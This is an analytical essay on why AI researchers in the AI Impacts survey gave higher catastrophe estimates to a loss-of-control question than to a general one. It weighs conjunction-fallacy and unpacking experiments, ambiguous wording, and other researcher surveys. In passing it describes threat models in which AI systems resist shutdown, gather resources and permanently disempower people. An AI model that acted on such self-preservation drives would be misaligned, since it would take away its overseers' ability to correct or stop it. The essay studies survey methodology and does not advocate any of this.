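### From a narrower question to a broader one

AI Impacts also reasons from the narrower questions to the general one, to support its finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome from AI. Spelled out for the control question, the inference has three steps:

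1. At least half of the people who got the control question answered 5% or more, and because they were a random group, about the same would be true of all respondents.
2. Each person would give the general question an answer at least as high as their control answer.
3. At least half of all respondents would therefore answer 5% or more to the general question.

The second step assumes that people's answers are consistent across the two wordings, and the gap between the means is a reason to doubt this. For instance, someone who had never considered losing control of AI might answer 10% to a question that mentions it and 3% to one that does not. That person would count towards the 5% figure in the first step but not in the third.

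If we use 10% instead of 5%, the same steps imply that at least half of respondents to the general question answered 10% or more, but only 47% did. This alone is weak evidence against the second step, since the difference between 47% and 51% could be due to chance. The difference between the means is stronger evidence.

The 5% finding does not depend on the inference, because the general question's median was 5% in both years. Using the inference, AI Impacts can also count the other 1,316 respondents as support, which makes the finding look about twice as well supported as it would with the general question alone.

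The inference matters more when AI Impacts pools all three extinction questions to study a smaller group, as it did with the researchers who had thought little about the social impacts of very capable machines. About a quarter of all the pooled answers came from the control question. If that question's wording raises people's answers, the pooled median for such a group could be higher than its median on the general question alone.

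The conjunction rule requires only that the risk from loss of control be no higher than the general risk. AI Impacts takes the answers about loss of control as given and treats them as a minimum for the general risk, which would raise the general median to at least 10%. One could just as well treat the general answers as a maximum for the risk from loss of control, which would lower that median to at most 5%. The surveys give no reason to prefer one correction over the other.

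## Experiments on how wording changes judged probability

AI Impacts suggested that the narrower question might have drawn the higher median in 2022 either by chance or because of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Mowshowitz saw the pattern again in 2023 and asked whether it was a conjunction fallacy. He also wondered whether mentioning loss of control had biased people or made them think for the first time about what might happen.

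The 10% median is too high if mentioning loss of control makes a catastrophe seem likelier than respondents would believe on reflection, but the 5% median is too low if the mention reminds them of a danger they had overlooked. Psychologists have studied both effects, though mostly in students, doctors and forecasters rather than AI researchers.

### How a plausible cause can raise an estimate

The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* described a fictional woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 88 students who judged how closely Linda resembled various types of people, 85% thought she was more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and most like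 a feminist. That is a reasonable judgment about resemblance. But when other students ranked the same statements by probability, the great majority also thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The description of Linda caused the error. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

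Something similar may have happened in the ESPAI. "Future AI advances" could mean better translation or faster drug discovery, which bear little resemblance to human extinction. Machines that nobody can control resemble it more closely, partly because many films have shown that scenario. Respondents who judged by resemblance would therefore give a higher probability on the question about loss of control. This is a conjecture, because the ESPAI did not measure how well either wording matched people's idea of an AI catastrophe.

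The students saw both statements about Linda, whereas each ESPAI respondent got only one extinction question. Tversky and Kahneman also ran experiments with separate groups. In July 1982 they recruited 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Everyone chose from nine options ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

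The second group gave estimates more than three times as high, even though the first group was estimating the chance of a break in relations with or without an invasion of Poland. The table compares this result with two others from the same paper and with the ESPAI means.

| Respondents | Broader event | Estimate | Narrower event | Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break in relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations | 0.47% | 3.4 |
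| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI catastrophe from any cause | 15.7% | AI catastrophe from loss of control | 20.5% | 1.3 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI catastrophe from any cause | 16.2% | AI catastrophe from loss of control | 19.4% | 1.2 |

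The first three rows give geometric means, which suit answers that differ by large multiples. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. The ESPAI rows give ordinary means, because a single answer of 0% makes a geometric mean zero. The ratios are therefore only roughly comparable, but they show that the ESPAI reversal is neither unusual nor especially large, since professional forecasters produced larger ones.

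Tversky and Kahneman thought the effect was smaller for the oil question than for the diplomatic one because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices. Few people who imagined a diplomatic break would have thought of Poland without help.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in judgments about crime. They told 171 students about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was again under police investigation, and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. For half of the students, one possible finding was that he had killed one of his employees, and 23% of them ranked this as more likely than drug addiction. The other half read that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% of them ranked this as more likely than drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that naming a cause or motive for an event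 tends to raise its estimated probability if the cause or motive explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind immediately.

Many ESPAI respondents probably thought that loss of control met the first two conditions. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 54% of those who read Russell's argument about misdirected AI systems said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. It is less clear that loss of control was hard to think of. Respondents who had heard of rogue AI might have thought of it when they read the general question, in which case naming it would add little, as with oil prices. That would fit the modest gap.

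### Why a time limit did not have the same effect

The 100-year question did not draw higher answers than the general one, perhaps because it adds a deadline instead of a cause.

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option was wrongly chosen by 58%. For a different group, the second option was that the man had had a heart attack and another, unrelated man was over 55, and only 29% chose it. Old age helps to explain a man's own heart attack but not a stranger's, so the link between the two facts seems to have caused about half of the errors.

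Other students ranked predictions about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds. None of the 96 thought he was more likely to run a mile in under 4 minutes than in under 4:06. But 76% thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and finish the mile in under 4 minutes than to achieve at least one of those two results alone. People easily see that a stricter limit makes an event less likely, but they often miss that an added detail does too when it describes how the event could happen.

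The three ESPAI questions fit this pattern, since the stricter deadline lowered the mean and the added cause raised it. However, the students saw all the predictions about the runner on one list and could compare them, while ESPAI respondents could not compare the three questions.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when a question combines a cause with its effect, people find it natural to consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, which might raise their estimate of both happening. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The probability of a catastrophe from loss of control is then 20% × 50%, or 10%. But a researcher who is thinking mainly of the 50% may answer 15% or 20%.

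People might instead misread the question and give the 50%, so Tversky and Kahneman checked for this in another version of the heart-attack problem, which asked students what percentage of men in the survey were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Those who broke the conjunction rule gave an average of 45%. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. If the first students had merely misread the question, the two averages should have been about the same. The lower average suggests that the conditional probability raised most of their answers without replacing them.

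### Reminding people of what they had overlooked

Tversky later worked with the psychologist Derek Koehler on a more general theory of such effects. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, set out its central formula. If H is the description someone is judging and A is the alternative, then

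judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s stands for "support", the strength of the evidence that the person has in mind for each description. The theory also assumes that support for a description stays the same or rises when someone spells out its parts. Psychologists call this spelling out "unpacking".

For example, suppose the phrase "an AI catastrophe" brings to mind 1 unit of support, and "no AI catastrophe" 19 units. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. A longer question about "an AI catastrophe from loss of control, misuse, an accident or any other cause" may remind the person of dangers they had missed. If support for a catastrophe rises to 2 units, the judged probability becomes 2/21, or about 9.5%, although the event is the same.

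Doctors show this effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", with "none of the above" getting 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also included appendicitis and two more diagnoses. These three and "none of the above" cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but the doctors gave them a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The estimates changed even though the doctors would already have known about appendicitis.

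The same team ran an experiment more like the ESPAI, in which each person judged only one possibility. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. On average, the physicians gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55% that he would live for between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live for more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

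Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overestimate whatever outcome a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half for the probability that the man would survive his stay in hospital and the other half for the probability that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, whereas such overestimation would push the total above 100%. The researchers concluded that people overestimate a possibility when a question leaves the alternatives vague. Here the alternative was obvious because the man could only survive or die.

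The control question may have received high answers simply because it named one cause and left the others vague. A question about misuse might have had the same effect. If AI researchers respond as the physicians did, separate groups asked about loss of control, misuse, accidents and other causes could give probabilities that add up to far more than the general figure. The 10% median would then be weak evidence of how dangerous researchers think loss of control is compared with other causes.

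The medical figures also show that people can overestimate the parts without rating any one of them above the whole. The physicians' probabilities for three ways of surviving add up to 150%, but the largest, 69%, was still below the 78% that the students gave for survival itself. The comparison is loose because these were different people in different countries. It still suggests that the ESPAI reversal requires more overestimation than the medical figures show, or that respondents answer the general question with very few causes in mind.

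Support theory allows such a reversal but does not predict it. In the example above, naming loss of control alone might produce 2 units of support, and naming the other causes might add 1. The full list would then have 3 units, more than the 1 unit for the unexplained phrase, as the theory requires. The answer to a question about loss of control would be 2/21, about 9.5%, against 5% for the general question. These numbers are invented, and others could remove the reversal.

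Respondents who give a higber number because the wording reminded them of a danger have not committed the conjunction fallacy. If they answered 10% to the question about loss of control and then got the general question, they could answer 10% or more without contradiction. The people in the other group made the mistake, because they gave a lower number without thinking of the danger. Someone who judged by resemblance, however, might lower their 10% after thinking about how many separate things would have to go wrong.

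### When naming causes lowers an estimate

Unpacking does not always raise estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 students in Britain and the United States a series of short descriptions and varied the examples in the questions about them. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that she hated "some types of pets", others "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions cover the same possibilities.

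When the question included no example, people's estimates averaged 56.2% across the descriptions. Adding an example that fitted well, such as tarantulas, barely changed the average (57.3%), but adding one that fitted badly, such as horses, lowered it to 44.6%. The researchers think people interpret a broad category through its most typical members, so a typical example adds nothing they did not already have in mind, while an untypical one draws attention to something that seems unlikely.

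*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) also found that listing typical examples had no effect on estimates, while listing untypical ones lowered them. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) adds that untypical examples can also raise an estimate if there is stronger evidence for them than for the examples people would otherwise have considered.

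Even the best evidence for support theory is mixed. In 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky ran three tests in which they expected unpacking to raise estimates, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that it did so in only two. In one of those two, people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than a trial that "will not result in a guilty verdict", probably because many had forgotten that a jury can fail to agree. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz described conditions in which the judged probabilities of all the parts add up to less than 100%, the opposite of what happened with the physicians.

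In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which a more detailed description often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already easily think of the details. They argue that a longer description takes more effort to process, and that people take this effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

For the ESPAI, the effect of naming loss of control therefore depends on what respondents had in mind when they read "future AI advances". It should have made little difference if they were already thinking mainly of loss of control, but if they were thinking mainly of misuse or gradual economic change, it could have raised or lowered their answers, depending on how plausible they found loss of control.

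None of these experiments matches the ESPAI exactly. The question about Sarah ended with "or some other types of pets", so the event stayed as broad as before. The ESPAI's control question left out every other cause, which should have lowered answers. Its higher mean is therefore more striking, and the ESPAI is closer to the experiment on Poland than to the one on pets.

ChatGPT and two widely signed letters on the dangers of AI came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which allows a weak test of the reminder explanation. If the control question works by reminding people of a neglected danger, the gap should have shrunk as the danger became better known. It shrank by 1.6 points, but that is only about half the standard error of the change, so it could easily be due to chance.

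### Whether expertise prevents the error

Statistical training reduces errors in judging probability in some settings, so machine learning researchers, who work with probabilities every day, might be less prone to them. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second question a higher number. Among advanced students who had taken a statistics course, 28% did.

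People also make fewer of these errors when asked for a number of people instead of a percentage. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when researchers state problems as frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman's results partly support him. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% of respondents made the error. That share fell to 11% when respondents also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

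All of these people, however, answered both questions, so they could have noticed a contradiction. ESPAI respondents saw only one of the two extinction questions, so they could not have noticed the gap even if they understood the conjunction rule perfectly. The forecasters in Istanbul also saw only one of their two questions.

A more charitable explanation is that respondents treated the question as evidence. A researcher who asks about loss of control presumably does not consider it absurd, so a respondent might reasonably raise their estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the unpacking effect but doubt that it fully explains it. The physicians in the heart-attack experiment knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and their answers still added up to 164%. In earlier experiments, people gave inflated estimates even when they knew that the experimenters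 had chosen the possibility at random.

### Whether the form of the answer changes the level

Some experiments change how people express a probability but keep the event the same. In the most extreme example, Karger and colleagues, who also ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, asked college graduates in two ways how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of almost a million.

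The group with the low answers first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Because this group received both the examples and the new format, the result does not show which had the larger effect.

If the same thing happens with AI researchers, the ESPAI medians could be far too high. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this in its FAQ. One is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that people write 5% when they mean a tiny number, but it is less convincing if they don't already have a number in mind. Someone who vaguely thinks a catastrophe is "unlikely but possible" might choose 5% on a scale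 from 0 to 100, but 1 in a million after reading about lightning.

AI Impacts also notes that many respondents gave higher answers. If respondents who answered 5% meant less than 1%, it would be unclear what others meant by 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if only those who answered around 5% were confused. This is evidence against a problem specific to small numbers, but changing the question format could still shift answers throughout the range.

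It also argues that people who think more about AI risk should come across other examples of rare events and lower their estimates. In fact, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. But worry may have led them to think about the subject, so comparing people with different levels of interest cannot show how more thought would change one person's estimate.

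The strongest reply is that there is no more reason to trust the low answers than the high ones. Examples such as lightning may lower estimates, just as a percentage scale may raise them. The probability of dying from lightning is also easy to calculate from records, unlike that of an AI catastrophe. AI Impacts adds that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, in people who lacked its respondents' quantitative training.

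Karger's result is therefore a reason to distrust the exact level of the ESPAI figures, but it does not explain the gap between them. Both extinction questions asked for a percentage and neither gave example odds, so any inflation from the format should have affected both groups. The format could still have changed the size of the gap. If a "1 in X" format lowered both means by a factor of ten, the 2023 difference would shrink from 3.2 percentage points to 0.32, although the mean for the loss-of-control question would still be about 1.2 times the mean for the general question.

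### How wording changed the same survey's timelines

Wording can strongly affect AI researchers' answers, as the ESPAI's questions about timing show. In 2023, as in 2022, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

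The effect was even larger when the team asked about jobs instead of tasks. "Full automation of labour" has the same definition as high-level machine intelligence, except that machines must outdo people in every occupation instead of every task. In the 2023 forecasts, high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labour had a 50% chance of arriving by 2116.

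This looks like the same kind of contradiction as between the extinction questions. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. A 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047 should therefore mean at least a 50% chance that they can do every occupation by then. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast makes no sense and would mostly disregard the 2116 figure, except to compare it with answers to the same question in other years.

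Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. When considering occupations, respondents may also have thought more about physical work, or given dates for when employers would actually replace people.

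If the list of jobs was responsible, it had the opposite effect to what support theory would suggest for a list of causes. Thinking about surgeons gives people reasons why full automation might take longer, because every occupation has to become automatable first. Any one cause is enough for a catastrophe, so each additional example adds a way for it to happen.

The mean answer to the loss-of-control question is 1.2 times the mean for the general extinction question, which looks small compared with the twofold and almost fourfold differences in the timelines. It would have been more surprising if the change in wording had made no difference. But the timelines also show that an effect can be large and recur across surveys without anyone knowing what caused it.

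### How to isolate the effect of mentioning control

The control question differs from the general one by mentioning loss of control and by excluding every other cause. A better experiment would separate these two changes by adding a version that mentions loss of control but still covers every cause, such as "future AI advances, through loss of control, misuse, an accident or any other cause". Because this version describes the same event as the general question, any difference between the answers to the two would come from the added words. If answers to the new version were at least as high as those to the control question, that would support the reminder explanation. If they matched answers to the general question while answers to the control question stayed higher, an explanation based on resemblance or conditional probability would be more likely.

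In four experiments with 1,115 people in total, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that lists of varied examples drew higher estimates overall than lists of similar ones. A list of three kinds of rogue AI might therefore draw lower estimates than a list that includes a rogue AI, an engineered virus and a misread radar.

Another version of the survey could ask only about misuse. If its answers were also higher than answers to the general question, the high estimate for loss of control would be a result of naming any single cause, and would not mean that researchers see loss of control as the main danger.

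The 2023 data allow a rough version of the reminder test. A random half of respondents had already rated eleven worrying scenarios, including one in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful. If the control wording works as a reminder, the gap should be smaller among those respondents.

With the 2023 group sizes, the gap within each half would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between the two gaps would have one of about 2.4 points. If the gap were zero among people who had seen the scenarios and 6.4 points among the rest, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, large enough to detect. If the scenarios only halved the gap, the analysis would probably not detect the effect. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because when Hadjichristidis and colleagues had students memorise examples beforehand instead of putting them in the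 question, the estimates did not change.

A new survey would need about 920 respondents per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two versions, if the true difference is 3.2 points and answers vary as much as they did in 2023. Four versions would take nearly 3,700 people, about 900 more than answered the whole 2023 survey.

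## What respondents may have meant

The conjunction fallacy can explain the gap only if respondents understood the control question as a narrower version of the general one. If they understood it differently, they may have given higher answers to the control question without making a mistake. Different interpretations were possible because AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire did not define "control", "advanced" or "disempowerment". An optional box let respondents comment on how they had interpreted the extinction questions.

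The alternative readings below are possibilities that the wording allows. The published results do not show how many respondents, if any, adopted each one.

### Taking the loss of control as given

AI Impacts interprets the control question as asking how likely it is both that people are unable to control advanced AI systems and that this causes extinction or something similar. One online commenter on the results read it the same way.

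But a respondent could also take the inability to control AI as given and estimate only how likely it is to end in catastrophe. People often read everyday questions this way. A person who is asked "How likely is the leak in the roof to ruin the ceiling?" will normally assume there is a leak.

A researcher could give a higher answer to the control question than to the general question without contradicting themselves, if they took the control question to mean the chance of catastrophe given that people lose control of AI. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that people will lose control, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Their answer to the control question would be 20%. On AI Impacts' reading, it would be the chance that both happen, which is 30% × 20%, or 6%. If the researcher also sees a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe from other causes, their answer to the general question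 would be 6% + 4%, or 10%.

The general question, about "future AI advances causing" the catastrophe, has the same grammar. But almost nobody doubts that AI will advance, so assuming that it will makes little difference to the answer.

A minority of respondents could have produced the whole gap in this way. If everyone held the beliefs in the example and 43% of them took the loss of control as given, the mean answer to the control question would be 12%. That is 1.2 times the general answer of 10%, the same ratio as between the 2023 means. If loss of control were the only possible cause of extinction, the general answer would be 6%, and only about 9% of respondents would need to take the loss of control as given to produce that ratio.

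Tversky and Kahneman looked for a similar misreading in their heart-attack problem and concluded that it did not explain most of the errors. However, they asked about men who were over 55 "and" had had a heart attack. The "and", which the control question lacks, makes it clear that both conditions count.

AI Impacts tested its survey questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. This should catch a misreading that most people share, but it can easily miss a rarer one. If 9% of people misread a question, there is a 39% chance that none of ten testers will.

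AI Impacts could remove the ambiguity by asking separately how likely people are to lose control of AI and how likely a catastrophe is if they do. Multiplying each respondent's two answers would give the probability it wanted.

### "AI advances" and "advanced AI systems"

The general question mentions "future AI advances", while the control question mentions "future advanced AI systems". An advance can be a small improvement, but an advanced system sounds like a very capable one. Respondents may therefore have answered the control question, but not the general one, on the assumption that such systems will exist.

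Assuming that very capable systems will exist could explain the gap even if respondents already thought such systems were likely. Suppose every respondent thought loss of control was the only way AI could cause the catastrophe, and gave very capable systems an 84% chance of ever existing. Taking those systems as given would raise the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%, which is the gap in 2023. If loss of control made up four fifths of the risk, respondents would have to put the chance of such systems at about 67% to produce the same gap.

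The five-outcome question is evidence against this explanation. Respondents were explicitly told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but their mean answer was no higher than for the general question in either year. A single adjective therefore probably did not raise the mean either, although the format of the five-outcome question may have lowered its answers.

### Control over machines or over people

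"Human inability to control" AI could also include failing to control what other people do with it. If governments cannot keep powerful AI systems away from terrorists, a respondent might call this a failure to control AI, even if the systems do exactly what the terrorists tell them. The control question would then cover much misuse as well as loss of control.

This reading makes the control question nearly as broad as the general one, so the answers should be close. It can make the control answers higher only if respondents also read the general question more narrowly than AI Impacts intended, as some may have. For example, if a group used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, a respondent might say that the group caused the extinction, not "AI advances".

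The table shows how the readings would affect one person's answer. This person puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% through loss of control, 3% through misuse and 1% through an accident, so their answer to the general question, as AI Impacts meant it, is 10%. They also see a 75% chance that advanced AI will ever exist and a 30% chance that people will lose control of it.

| How the person reads the control question | Answer |
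|---|---|
| People lose control of AI and this causes the catastrophe | 6% |
| The same, assuming that advanced AI exists | 8% |
| People lose control of AI, or fail to stop others from misusing it | 9% |
| The catastrophe happens, assuming that people have lost control | 20% |

Only the last reading gives an answer above 10%. But if the person also left misuse out of the general question, their answer to that question would fall to 7%, and the 8% and 9% in the table would exceed that answer too.

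Other parts of the survey may have influenced what people thought "control" meant. In the printed 2022 questionnaire, Russell's argument about misdirected AI systems comes shortly before the extinction questions. Respondents who saw both would probably have thought of machines as the uncontrollable party before they thought of people. Since respondents got different selections of questions, the printed order does not show how many saw both.

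### What counts as severe disempowerment

Both questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" alongside extinction, so they also cover futures in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. For example, machines might permanently run every army and factory and keep people alive as dependants. The word "similarly" limits this to losses about as grave as extinction, but respondents had to decide which losses qualify.

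AI Impacts concedes that many respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind, and notes that AI researchers often seem to worry more about other problems. It warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, especially if extinction and disempowerment make people think of different causes.

The cause named in a question may also have affected which outcomes respondents thought of. If people could never regain control of the machines that ran their world, they would arguably be disempowered by definition. The control question may therefore have led respondents to count disempowerment, while those who got the general question may have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

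Suppose a researcher thinks loss of control has a 3% chance of killing everyone and a 7% chance of leaving people alive but powerless. They would answer 3% if they considered only extinction and 10% if they considered both outcomes. AI Impacts could test whether this explains the gap between answers to the two questions by asking both about extinction alone. If it does, the gap should shrink or disappear.

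Not everyone thinks disempowerment would be bad. When the 2023 results came out, one reader argued online that seemingly contradictory answers could be consistent if some respondents thought severe disempowerment was good. A commenter on the essay *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objected that "disempowerment" could mean either that people live comfortably on less than 1% of the world's income or that AI keeps them poor and oppressed. The commenter found the comfortable version acceptable and more likely.

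This view may partly explain why the general question had a higher mean answer than the five-outcome question in 2023, although a comfortable life without power may not be a severe enough loss to fit the wording.

Some respondents may have expected machines to rule well, but that does not explain the higher answers to the control question, because both extinction questions ask how likely the outcome is, not how bad it would be. It may even make the gap between the answers harder to explain. People with this expectation might hand over power willingly, which could count as disempowerment through AI advances but not as an inability to control AI.

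### What researchers worry about without prompting

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from University College London that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Answers to an open question can show which dangers researchers think of unprompted.

The team found 165,226 authors who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in the summer of 2024. It analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

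| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Replacement of human labour |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
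| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The last three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, less than malicious use alone. One respondent in the malicious-use category rejected the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried about people using much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and policy. But the figure is compatible with the ESPAI medians, because people can think extinction is possible without it being their greatest worry. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity might well name misinformation as their greatest worry.

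The finding is more useful for judging what respondents had in mind when they read "future AI advances". If few researchers think of losing control of AI unprompted, the control question may have reminded many of them of it. But the general question mentions extinction, which may be enough to make people think of loss of control. The open question did not mention extinction, so it may have brought quite different dangers to mind.

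Respondents' concerns also seem to depend on what they expect of future AI. Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-level abilities, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). This gives some support to the idea that respondents would give higher risk estimates if a question led them to assume that advanced AI will be built.

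O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe reveals little about uncertainty or disagreement and prevents people from describing risks in their own terms. They overstate the point about disagreement, since the ESPAI answers range from 0% to well above 50%. But a percentage alone cannot show what kind of catastrophe a respondent imagined, which is why the two extinction questions are so hard to compare.

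AI Impacts has in turn criticised the London survey, in comments on an earlier report of its results. It put the response rate at 4% and said the report described no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. It also objected that the team had not been transparent about how it chose the population, and had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

The 2026 paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and 4.3% remained after exclusions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 14% of the researchers invited reached the last question. The 2026 paper explains how the team chose its population and reports that they dropped people who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

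Nonresponse bias would have to be very large to change the main finding. If researchers who worry most about existential risk had been half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would still be under 7%.

### How well researchers know the arguments

How respondents understood "inability to control" may also depend on whether they had heard the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly those who had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded.

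A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The term refers to the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The share was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the name for Russell's point that capable systems will try to keep running and gather resources whatever their task. According to the detailed results, 21% knew this second term well or fairly well, though the abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

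In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though some may not have known the name for this idea. But 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only 15% agreed with this among those who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), compared with 41% of the rest.

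Someone who is sure that people can always switch AI off should answer close to 0% to the control question as AI Impacts meant it. But if they read the question as assuming that control has been lost, they might answer 50%, because they think losing control would be disastrous even though it will never happen. A survey could check for this misreading by asking whether people can always switch AI off and seeing how those who say yes answer the control question.

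Field also found that some experts do not see rogue AI as the main danger. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another was more concerned about corporations using AI unethically. People with these views might give a low number on the control question, or stretch "inability to control" to include the harms they worry about.

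The same survey included an experiment somewhat relevant to whether mentioning loss of control changes people's minds. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions about AI risk barely changed, whichever text people read. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per text, far too few to detect an effect as small as the gap between the ESPAI questions.

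Interviews show in more detail than surveys how researchers respond when someone explains the control problem to them. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all came from NeurIPS and ICML 2021, the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample a few months later. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI.

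In *Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about the first 86 interviews, Gates (2022) reported that about 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety but only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Very few knew the details of the arguments, so Gates explained them, including the claim that highly intelligent systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being switched off or limited in pursuing their goals.

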